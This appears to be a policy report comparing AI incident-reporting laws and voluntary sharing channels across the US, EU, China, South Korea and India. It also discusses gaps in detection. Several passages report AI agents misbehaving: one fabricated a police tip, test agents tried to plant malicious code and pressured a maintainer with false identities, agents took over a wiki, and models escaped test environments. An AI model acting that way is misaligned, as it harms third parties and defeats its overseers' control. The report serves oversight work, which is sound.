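California's law applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

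- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

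A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight". The law does not count information that people could easily find elsewhere.

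The reporting duty covers every frontier developer, but the penalty clause applies only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller company that trained a frontier model and concealed a fatal incident would break the law, but the Attorney General could not fine it under that clause. New York's penalty clause has the same limit.

Gomez and colleagues criticised SB 53 for covering the theft of model weights only after it results in harm. The statute supports the criticism, but the wording they cite, "death, bodily injury, or property damage", matches the definition of a critical safety incident in a different chapter, which protects whistleblowers. The definition for company reports requires death or bodily injury. If thieves used stolen weights to empty thousands of bank accounts without injuring anyone, the theft would not qualify under the weight-theft heading.

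The wider definition helps determine which employees the whistleblower rules protect, namely those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It does not require anyone to report a theft.

The 24-hour rule does not close the gap either. It applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, but a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only once it has caused a death or an injury. Gomez and colleagues are also right that only one of the four triggers, deception by a model, does not require confirmed harm.

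The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act has the same harm condition for stolen weights. An earlier version lacked that condition and covered the theft, accidental release or escape of weights if the event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Under that version, company D might have had to report the theft of D2 as soon as it confirmed the theft. Legislators then repealed and replaced the article. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the replacement also cut the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

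New York kept a shorter reporting deadline than California, 72 hours rather than 15 days. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, so a company still investigating a death could miss New York's deadline before California's 15 days begin.

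Neither law limits how long a company may take to discover an incident. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents* reports that one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026, and that nobody detected it for 72 days. Even if this had been a critical safety incident, the company would have had until mid-October to report it to California.

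New York's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) will receive the reports required by the state's RAISE Act, and large developers must register through its portal by 1 January 2027. The state's Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

California and New York both keep individual reports out of their public records and will publish anonymised totals each year, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. California's office may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. That list includes no foreign authority, so a warning for Germany would probably have to go through the federal government. IRMI's account of the New York law refers more broadly to "other governmental entities", which might include foreign ones.

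### Illinois and the federal bills

Illinois' SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the Illinois requirements as similar to California's, with the addition of independent audits of safety compliance. These audits, which the California and New York laws don't provide for, could reveal incidents that a company had failed to report.

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the Frontier Act, a federal bill with broader reporting triggers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that three of the bill's four triggers require no harm: unauthorised access to weights, a model's deception of its developer, and loss of control. The bill would thus cover the theft that California and New York leave out.

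The bill would also block state laws on incident reporting. Transformer reported that several analysts had pointed out this could happen before the federal system was ready, leaving developers for a time with no AI-specific duty to report to anybody. The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a more specific power than the export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5. Congress had apparently not passed the bill by late November, when New York was still preparing to enforce a law of the kind it would block.

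A separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would require companies to report unauthorised access, theft, and signs that a model is trying to evade human oversight, deceive its operators or resist being shut down. Companies would usually not have to report behaviour that appears only because testers set out to provoke it, unless it suggested that the model would do the same in ordinary use.

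Neither of these bills clearly covers a jailbreak by an ordinary user. A Senate bill published in July comes closer, since its definitions list model theft and attempts to circumvent a model's safety mechanisms as attacks on AI systems (U.S. Senate, 2026). A jailbreak would therefore count as an attack, but the definition alone does not require anyone to report it.

### China, South Korea and India

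China's rules cover cybersecurity incidents in general. The Cyberspace Administration of China sorts incidents into four grades by their effects, and operators must report those in the top three. An incident can reach the lowest reportable grade if it causes direct losses above 5 million yuan (about $700,000) or exposes the personal data of more than a million people. Most companies have four hours to tell the provincial cyberspace authority, and operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to tell their regulator and the police. Both must file a full report within 30 days of dealing with the incident.

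These deadlines are far shorter than those in the AI laws, but the rules apply to harm to networks, systems and data. The theft of a model could qualify because its weights are data. A jailbreak that produced a convincing scam letter probably would not, since the company's systems would have kept working normally.

South Korea has an AI law but no deadline for reporting individual incidents. Its AI Basic Act requires developers of the largest models to identify and reduce risks, set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry may therefore learn how a company handles incidents without learning about each one. The Act's fines are small (30 million won, or roughly $20,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing them.

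India relies on general cyber law. Directions that CERT-In issued in April 2022 require organisations to report listed incidents within six hours of noticing them. The list includes unauthorised access, data theft, and attacks or suspicious activity affecting systems related to AI and machine learning. Organisations must report these incidents even if no one is injured. The directions therefore cover stolen model weights more clearly than SB 53, which is specific to frontier models.

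### Control incidents and misuse

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the document uses the term "super intelligence" because a recent executive order told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with it in official communications.

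The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. For example, companies should give agents only the access that a task requires, watch for attempts to copy model weights, and keep logs that the agents cannot alter. After an incident, they should not restart the agents until they have checked that the controls work, possibly by replaying what the agent did to see whether the strengthened controls would have caught it.

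The main new concept is a "control incident", which the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls on their task or on human oversight. A near miss is an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it, which excludes misuse by a person. If a criminal jailbreaks an agent and orders it to break into a bank, the agent is following instructions, even though its developer never wanted it to accept them. The same applies if the criminal hides the order in a web page that the agent reads (prompt injection). But if the agent breaks into the bank on its own initiative while trying to finish a harmless task, the break-in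 can be a control incident.

The definition does cover a July 2026 episode in Britain. The UK's AI Security Institute gave agents a cybersecurity challenge, and in ten of 122 runs they took unauthorised actions in the real world. Without being told to, one agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press a maintainer, who refused. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* cautions that the figures do not show how often commercial products behave this way, because the institute had switched off some safeguards and allowed internet access.

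The op-ed supports the distinction because different causes may require different investigations. After a jailbreak, investigators look for a person and that person's method. After a control incident, they examine the agent's task, permissions and training. Counting the two together would make it hard to tell whether criminals were becoming more skilful or agents less reliable.

The drawback is that victims of misuse get less attention. A co-founder of the security company Mitiga, who wrote the TechRadar article, objects that the definition excludes attacks by prompt injection and that the practices are not written for the organisations that agents attack. Mitiga has a commercial interest here, but the gap is real. NIST's work on misuse and malfunction might fill it, but MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes guidance on them as only a possibility.

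In their voluntary incident practices, NIST, the NSA and CISA ask companies to notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised and to meet their existing legal duties. The agencies ask companies to then voluntarily tell NIST and the NSA about control incidents and near misses. They also recommend informing the public, where appropriate, "as early as feasible", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The National Law Review expects courts and insurers to treat the practices as a benchmark for reasonable conduct, which could put pressure on companies even though the practices create no duty to report.

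### Stolen weights with no known harm

Suppose the theft of D2 happens in February 2027, when the New York law is in force. Company D is a large frontier developer whose model is available in the EU and New York. On 6 February, evidence in its logs makes theft probable, and on 20 February a seller's sample confirms it. No one is known to have been harmed.

California and New York do not require a report, because the theft has not resulted in death or injury. New York's "reasonable belief" standard does not change this, because the belief must be that a critical safety incident has occurred. If D2 later helps somebody injure a patient, the duty to report arises, but company D may never find out. The summaries of the Illinois law are too general to determine whether it requires a report.

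In the EU, Article 73 does not apply because D2 is a general-purpose model, not a high-risk system. Article 55 applies if D2 has systemic risk, but the theft might not meet the definition of a serious incident. If company D has signed the Code of Practice, it should report within five days of reasonably suspecting the theft, which means by 11 February, 26 days before the first public copy appears on 9 March.

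If model weights are stolen, the server's location could affect reporting duties more than any AI law. An Indian company storing the weights would have six hours to report the theft to CERT-In. A company in China would usually have four hours if the theft were graded serious enough to report, and it might need to estimate its losses to determine the grade. South Korea requires no immediate report. The Frontier Act, if Congress passed it, would cover the theft anywhere in the United States.

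The October practices do not cover the theft if the contractor or an intruder copied the files, but they would if one of company D's own agents had copied them without being told to.

### A jailbreak with victims in three countries

In March 2027 a criminal uses a jailbreak to make company E's model write code for breaking into computer networks. He uses the code against a hospital in Germany, an insurer in New York and a retailer in India, and steals patient and customer records. The hospital cancels operations for two days, but nobody is injured.

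All three victims probably have to report the break-ins, but under general laws. The hospital has 72 hours to notify the German data protection authority under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The insurer also has 72 hours, under the cybersecurity rules of New York's Department of Financial Services. The retailer has six hours to tell CERT-In. The victims are unlikely to mention a jailbreak, since they have seen only the code, but not how the criminal wrote it.

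Company E can detect the jailbreak if it checks for it, but has no duty to report it in California or New York because no one has died and the losses are far below $1 billion. Even an attack above those thresholds might not count, because the law covers cyberattacks that a model conducts without meaningful human oversight, and here a person chose the targets and ran the code. The result might be different if he had let an agent attack the hospital unsupervised.

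Of the AI regimes, the EU's is the most likely to require a report. The model indirectly contributed to a serious cybersecurity breach, so a signatory to the Code would have five days to report it. The five days start only once company E knows its model was involved, and they may never start if the company does not search its records and the police do not trace the code to the model. The two-day limit for critical infrastructure probably does not apply to the hospital, because the disruption was not irreversible.

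The October practices exclude the case because a person instructed the model. South Korea and China have a role only if victims or affected networks are there.

The authorities could therefore receive three reports of break-ins and perhaps one of a jailbreak, with nothing to connect them. New York's Department of Financial Services could have the insurer's report while DIGIT, an office in the same department, had received nothing from company E. Apart from voluntary exchanges between companies, the best chance of connecting the attacks would be for somebody to notice the same code in all three.

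### One system and one event

Some critics consider the EU's approach too narrow even when harm is clear. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) object in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* that the draft guidelines on Article 73 assume an incident is a single occurrence caused by one AI system.

They give the example of pricing software at German petrol stations, where competing programs reacted to each other and prices rose without any agreement. No single program had malfunctioned, so each provider could truthfully deny having caused the increase. To show how quickly such interactions can cause harm, they cite the "Flash Crash" of 2010, in which automated trading systems reacted to each other and nearly a trillion dollars of market value disappeared within minutes.

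A cyberattack can also consist of many small steps. Fernández Ashman and colleagues cite state-linked hackers who divided an attack into tasks that each looked innocent to Claude. In their view, the draft guidelines would not clearly make this reportable, because the harm came from the tasks combined. SB 53 has a related weakness, since it defines catastrophic risk in terms of "a single incident".

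The objection applies more to the draft guidelines than to the Act. Article 3(49) covers harm that a system causes indirectly, so it could include harm to which several systems contributed. The hacking example also concerns a general-purpose model, so Article 55 is more relevant. But a provider decides whether to report by looking at its own system, and it may not know what the other systems did. Broader guidelines would help only if somebody could compare reports from several providers.

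Fernández Ashman and colleagues want a confidential way for users, researchers and whistleblowers to make reports, which the draft guidelines do not provide. California and New York already accept reports from the public. A member of the public could tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a pattern across several products, but the office only has to review reports from developers and may ignore the rest.

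### The case for narrow triggers

Broad triggers can produce more reports than an authority can read. New York's earlier bill listed the "unauthorized use of a frontier model" as a possible safety incident, but only if there was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Without that requirement, a large company that closed 200 misused accounts a day could have had to file 73,000 reports a year in that category alone. The requirement would have excluded most of these reports, but the company would still have had to assess each case.

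A narrow trigger is also easier to apply. A company can usually establish whether somebody has died, but "increased risk" is open to dispute, and a wrong answer can cost $1 million. Some companies would protect themselves by reporting everything, and others would report as little as they thought the wording allowed. Assessing borderline cases would be most burdensome for smaller developers, which California's legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening.

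An office that collected detailed reports would also be a target for hackers, as a jailbreak clearinghouse would. Both states exempt the reports from public records laws, but this does not protect them from theft.

These arguments are strong for jailbreaks, which are common and vary greatly in importance, but weak for confirmed thefts of weights. Known thefts are rare, so a duty to report them would probably produce only a few reports a year. A theft can often be confirmed from server logs, and the report need not contain anything that would help another thief. Waiting for an injury saves the authorities very little work and, as in L-4, may leave them too late to contain the files.

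A legislature could require developers to promptly report every confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights, but to report jailbreaks only above an agreed level of severity. Because developers have an incentive to underrate severity, someone else would have to set that level and check their ratings.

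## Channels for sharing reports across borders

In the hypothetical case of company E, authorities in three countries receive reports of break-ins but can't tell that the same jailbreak was used in all three. Someone has to share information to connect the cases. A company can contact the people its system has harmed, send a report to an exchange whose members pool their findings, or publish a bulletin that anyone can read. These audiences need different information. An affected hospital needs to know which records an intruder took, another developer needs the jailbreak prompts to test its own model, and the public needs a warning without the prompts.

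### Telling the affected company

The most direct channel is a private message to the affected organisation. OpenAI's *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy* covers flaws that OpenAI finds in other organisations' software. OpenAI generally follows the recipient's own reporting procedure. It prefers security email addresses and private reports on GitHub, and by default avoids public trackers, where attackers could also read the report.

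Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has similar rules for AI models. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities, including universal jailbreaks, and puts most other weaknesses in a model's behaviour in a separate category.

A private message reaches only the companies the sender thinks to contact. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, observe that some researchers tell one AI developer about a flaw and overlook others with the same problem. They propose a Disclosure Coordination Center that would send standardised reports to everyone affected. Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed a similar clearinghouse a year later.

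### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of over 120 organisations including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, published a draft plan for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a channel for sharing reports about AI agents. Members would report any incident in which an AI system enters or exploits another party's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it lacks permission. They would also report certain near misses and preserve evidence such as prompts, tool calls and credentials, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026).

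The draft sets four deadlines:

1. Members notify affected organisations as soon as possible. Cybersecurity Dive reports a limit of 72 hours for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data.
2. They send SAFE a confidential initial report within four business days.
3. They publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days, "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints".
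4. They provide an update on repairs within 90 days.

A company that discovered an incident on a Thursday would have until the following Wednesday to send the confidential report. The public report is less certain, because a company that did not want to publish it could probably find a legal or investigative reason to delay it.

The draft also states that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". If an agent attacks a real company because it mistook the company's network for a simulation, the member still has to report the attack. This rule may make SAFE broader than the US agencies' October practices, which exclude actions that a person told the agent to take. But SAFE's triggers depend on what the AI system itself does, so they would not clearly cover company E, whose model only wrote the code that a criminal then used, or the theft of model weights by a human intruder.

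SAFE staff would look for failures that recur across incidents and recommend ways to prevent them. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) suggests that the exchange could publish tests, detection rules and model configurations for others to reuse. A hospital in a country with no members could then benefit without seeing the confidential reports.

The main weakness is that companies would get no legal protection for reporting. Under the draft, "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", and TinyFish's *Flight Recorders Without Immunity* points out that a victim's lawyers could demand the logs a company had preserved for SAFE. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. It is unclear whether they will still want to after an incident that could lead to a lawsuit.

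SAFE's designers modelled it on NASA's aviation reporting system, which protects people who file reports. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, the pilot and former UN official Gabriel Accascina describes mishearing a partly blocked radio call and briefly entering controlled airspace. He reported the mistake because NASA would protect his identity and because prompt reporting gave him limited immunity. A reader replied that lawmakers would be unlikely to offer AI companies the same protections. The reader also noted that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft whether or not its pilot files a report, whereas an outside body would depend on AI companies to volunteer the evidence. Accascina called this a good point but answered that SAFE would at least provide a common record.

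Accascina criticizes the draft over who would run the exchange. Governments could take part only as "non-controlling observers", and the draft includes no international public institution. He wants bodies such as the OECD and the UN to help define the categories and distribute the lessons, but not to see confidential reports or hold a veto. He proposes that reports stay confidential and lessons become public by default, with narrow, time-limited exceptions.

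SAFE is still a proposal, and the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* lists it as a current request for comments. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belonged to the alliance in August, as Cybersecurity Dive noted, although both companies' models had recently broken into other organisations' systems. Hugging Face, one of those organisations, helped write the draft. If membership stays the same, SAFE might receive a report of such an attack from the victim but not from the developer, which has the agent's logs.

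### The Frontier Model Forum

The largest US developers already have a channel of their own. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in 2023. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* names six participants, the four founders plus Amazon and Meta, and limits the exchange to three subjects:

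- weaknesses in models, including jailbreaks;
- threats of unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons.

This list covers both jailbreaks and attempts to steal model weights. The agreement also limits recipients to using the information for safety and security purposes. For example, a company that receives a rival's list of jailbreak prompts can use it to test its own model or improve its filters.

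According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, members have exchanged jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and improved safety protocols, and have used them to strengthen their models. The update does not give the number of reports or how long a report usually takes to reach the other five companies. A developer in France or China would not receive these reports through this agreement. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier companies and to explore channels with governments.

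The Frontier Model Forum stresses that sharing differs from reporting. Sharing is continuous and runs in several directions, while a report goes to an authority after a defined event. The Forum's May 2026 workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), state that it has no role in mandatory reporting. The Forum would leave near misses and weak signals to voluntary channels, and it warns against rules under which sharing a finding would trigger a duty to report it.

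The Forum's members would have to comply with any such reporting duty, so they have an interest in keeping it narrow. Their argument is still reasonable, because companies would share less if they had to file an official report whenever they told a rival about a suspicious prompt. But six companies could then know about a widespread jailbreak while no authority did. The Forum could address this by publishing the number of jailbreak methods its members had exchanged and how many platforms each method had affected, without naming the companies or describing the methods.

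### US government exchanges

President Trump's AI Action Plan of 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC. Several industries already have such centres, where companies exchange warnings about attacks. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported in February that the government was still discussing the planned centre with industry and that Nick Andersen, a senior official at the cybersecurity agency CISA, knew of no completion date. Before the Action Plan, in January 2025, CISA (2025) published a playbook for AI security incidents that explains how companies, agencies and international partners can share information voluntarily, and what the agency does with it.

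In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for flaws in ordinary software. AI models are now finding many of these flaws. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI developers, banks and utilities use it to avoid scanning for the same flaws twice and to decide which to fix first. Reports of AI misuse, such as someone jailbreaking a chatbot to write scam letters, would have no obvious use there.

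Gold Eagle's procedure would suit an AI bulletin. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, Gold Eagle takes in reports, validates them, removes duplicates and discloses the flaws through a platform at Carnegie Mellon University. If five companies reported the same jailbreak in different words, a bulletin's staff could merge the reports so that nobody counted them as five threats.

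US agencies have also issued at least one public warning about the misuse of AI models. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned that six companies based in China had run large-scale distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

The US–China incident channel announced the same month, by contrast, is a direct line between two governments. It is best suited to urgent questions, such as whether anyone controls an agent that is attacking a power grid. It is poorly suited to routine warnings, because each government would have to pass them on to its own hospitals, banks and developers.

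### Company disclosures as private bulletins

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also publish information about misuse of their models, but each company chooses which cases to include. Their statements about distillation are easy to compare because all three addressed the same threat. The table uses the summary in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*.

| Company | Form | Duration or trend | Actors |
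|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Memo to a US congressional committee, February 2026 | Continued despite stronger defences | DeepSeek |
| Anthropic | Public statement, February 2026 | Not given in the summary | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, all Chinese |
| Google | Blog post | Attempts had increased | Not given in the summary |

DeepSeek may be a repeat actor. Microsoft and OpenAI investigated it soon after it released a model in January 2025, and OpenAI accused it again about a year later. The two dates suggest a lasting threat, but they are not enough to calculate persistence, because the activity may have stopped and resumed in between.

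The number of accused companies also rose from three in Anthropic's statement to six in the agencies' warning. This doesn't show that more companies had begun such attacks, because Anthropic was describing attacks on its own model, while the agencies covered the models of four developers and may have had other sources.

The three developers had not provided evidence of how far Chinese models depended on distillation. They said the volume of large-scale data requests indicates how common the attacks are, but the records of those requests are their own, and they compete with the companies they accuse. The accusations may still be true, but a bulletin should label them as the developers' claims until somebody else has checked the records.

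A common template would make these disclosures more useful. Each disclosure could list the dates of the first and latest detection, the countries involved, when the company began looking, and whether it had reported the same actor before. None of this would reveal prompts or identify victims.

### Handling labels

People are more willing to share a warning if they can control who sees it next. Security teams mark these limits with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams.

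| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who received it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients of the organisation who need it |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

Gate 15's *Weekly Security Sprint EP 173. Information Sharing, Strategies, and AI* (2026) lists a security bulletin labelled TLP:CLEAR from the Environmental Protection Agency and WaterISAC, the sharing centre for US water utilities.

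One incident may need several labels. For the invented jailbreak J-31, staff could send the working prompts to developers as TLP:AMBER+STRICT. TLP:RED would be too narrow, because the recipient could not share the prompts with the engineers who maintain the filter. A description of the fraud could go to banks as TLP:GREEN, and a short public warning could be TLP:CLEAR.

The labels depend on trust and have no legal force of their own. A recipient who ignores them may receive no further warnings, but a TLP:RED label would not stop a court from ordering a company to hand over the document.

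### A format that software can read

If each organisation writes its warnings in its own style, staff elsewhere have to retype them before they can compare dates or count countries. Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX), an open standard for describing cyber threats, gives each fact a fixed place. Organisations use one type of STIX record, a "sighting", to report that somebody has observed a known threat. Company B's record of J-31 might contain these entries, in simplified form.

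| STIX field | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `sighting_of_ref` | J-31 | The threat that the company observed |
| `first_seen` | 15 March | First known use on platform B |
| `last_seen` | 22 June | Latest known use |
| `where_sighted_refs` | Company B | Who observed it |
| `created` | 2 April | When the company made the record |
| `object_marking_refs` | TLP:GREEN | Who may see the record |

When company B made the record on 2 April, it would also have entered that date as the first sighting. After finding the earlier use in its logs, it could change `first_seen` to 15 March and send out the new version. Other organisations' software would then update its copy, and anyone measuring spread would get the corrected date.

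A single sighting is not enough to measure persistence, because it would record the same two dates whether people used a jailbreak only on 15 March and 22 June or also on every day in between. Company B would need to send a separate sighting for each month in which it detected J-31. The exchange's members would also have to agree on extra fields, such as when a company began to search and whether a case is ended, silent or stable.

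### What stops organisations from sharing

**Trade secrets.** The evidence SAFE would have members keep would help investigators, but it includes an agent's prompts, tools and permissions, which can also show a competitor how the company built the agent. The Frontier Model Forum's limits on how shared information is used reduce this risk, but engineers will still remember good ideas they read. Companies may therefore prefer to share the jailbreak without describing the system it worked on.

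**Competition law.** When rivals exchange information, competition authorities may suspect them of coordinating against customers or other companies. People familiar with the exchange on distillation told Bloomberg, whose article Hindustan Times carried, that uncertainty about antitrust rules was limiting what the companies shared. Telling a rival how to recognise an attack is probably easier to defend than agreeing with that rival to refuse service to a particular company. Published guidance with examples of both would help.

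**Legal liability.** A former US council for critical infrastructure gave participants legal protections so they could discuss incidents candidly. Its replacement, ANCHOR-CI, omits them, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share certain information about cyber threats, was close to expiring in November 2026. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears* (2026) reports that a US task force met that month to discuss how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. These organizations may be hard to persuade if the Act's protection lapses.

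**Data protection.** Chatbot conversations can contain the names of users and victims, and EU law restricts the transfer of personal data to other countries. A company can usually remove names from a description of a jailbreak. Removing personal data is harder when tracking repeat offenders, because two companies can establish that they banned the same person only by comparing details such as email addresses or payment records. If a bulletin left out all such details, readers could still learn that a method had returned, but not whether the same person was using it.

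Governments may classify what their intelligence agencies know about an attack, which keeps that information from the people best placed to stop it. Hersman (2026) argues for an AI threat fusion center in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*. In other fields, fusion centers bring together analysts from several organizations to combine what they know.

Export policy can also cut off a foreign partner. For a time the Trump administration blocked US companies from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models for safety testing. It lifted the block on 11 October 2026, as CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reported. The block did not cover incident reports, but if US testers had found a serious jailbreak a week before a model's release, the institute could not have checked the finding or tested a defence until the model was public. One government's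 decision can therefore interrupt cooperation between national institutes, which is a reason for a bulletin to have more than one source of technical advice.

### The proposal for an international registry

On 13 October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter calling for an international body to oversee AI systems capable of cyberattacks. The body would set standards for containing these systems during development and testing, and would keep a registry, eventually public, of significant security incidents. UA.News' *350 scientists call for international AI safety body*, relaying an ABC News Australia report, gives lower figures of 350 scientists and 31 countries, possibly from an earlier count of signatures.

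The letter responded to cases in which AI models escaped from test environments and broke into outside systems. Like SAFE, the registry would therefore focus on what AI systems do themselves. It is unclear whether it would also accept reports of people using jailbreaks for fraud or stealing model weights.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia who signed the letter, compared the proposal to independent investigations of aviation accidents, which let the whole industry learn from one company's mistake. The signatories also argue that companies' voluntary commitments are not enough. A standards body may soon support those commitments. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan to launch one, without government oversight, by early 2027. A developer-controlled body could set useful technical rules, but it would have less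 reason than an independent one to publish its founders' failures.

Accascina draws on his experience of internet governance to argue for involving other countries early. In 1998 the US government began a process that led to private management of the internet's names and addresses, and disputes about its legitimacy lasted until 2016. He does not want industry to wait for governments, but he argues that other countries are easy to include while a system is still a draft and much harder to include once its categories and working relationships are fixed.

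Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter and has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not existential risks. That view does not count against a registry, since aviation investigators spend much of their time on engineering failures. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters in response to the incidents that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. This is a stronger objection to a registry for incidents within the EU, but the Act does not oblige a company to warn a hospital in Brazil or India.

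The registry would also attract hackers, as a jailbreak clearinghouse would. Governments might refuse to send a foreign body details of attacks on their power grids, and agreeing on the registry's rules could take years. If the body could punish companies, they might report as little as possible, but without any powers it might receive only what they chose to send. The UN's drug advisory shows that a largely voluntary system can receive reports from over 150 countries, although much of its evidence comes from public laboratories, which have less to lose by reporting than an AI company does.

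A small central index would avoid some of these problems. It could hold an identifier for each threat, the dates, the reporting countries and a contact, while the prompts and logs stayed with national authorities. In the case of company E, the authorities in Germany, New York and India could each submit the hash of the malicious code. If the hashes matched, the index would put the three offices in touch within minutes, without any of them sending a patient's record abroad. If the criminal had altered the code for each victim, the hashes would differ and analysts would have to compare the code itself.

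## Reporting gaps and how to estimate what is missing

A central index can connect only the cases that somebody submits to it. The reporting gap is the set of incidents that occurred but did not reach a given record. An incident can drop out at four points. The table uses invented figures to follow 1,000 frauds committed with the help of AI models.

| Loss | Example | Frauds left |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody detects the event | A donor never learns that the charity was fake | 600 |
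| Somebody detects it but does not recognise it as an AI incident | A bank records an ordinary fraud, unaware that the caller's voice was synthetic | 240 |
| Somebody recognises it but does not report it | A developer closes the criminal's account and tells nobody | 120 |
| The report arrives too late for a warning | A police force sends its cases at the end of the year | 60 |

A law that made everyone promptly report every incident they recognised would raise the final figure from 60 to 240, but no further, because the other 760 frauds would still be undetected or mistaken for something else.

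### Who sees the signs and who sees the harm

A developer can find a suspicious request in its logs before anyone uses the answer, but someone else holds the evidence of harm, such as the defrauded pensioner's bank in the earlier example. The developer may decide it has nothing to report because it knows of no harm, and the bank may decide the same because it doesn't know that an AI system was involved.

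A developer may also know about an event and decide that it does not qualify for disclosure. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki for software developers. Outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective later found about 17,000 posts there, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI officials already knew about the episode. According to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*, the company said it had not disclosed the episode because it did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had reported before.

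The first reason is a problem of case definitions, since an event that fell short of a security breach had no category of its own. The second would make it hard for any bulletin to measure persistence, because if companies report a type of behaviour only when it is new, the record will show only one event even if the behaviour continues every week.

### Countries that look harder find more

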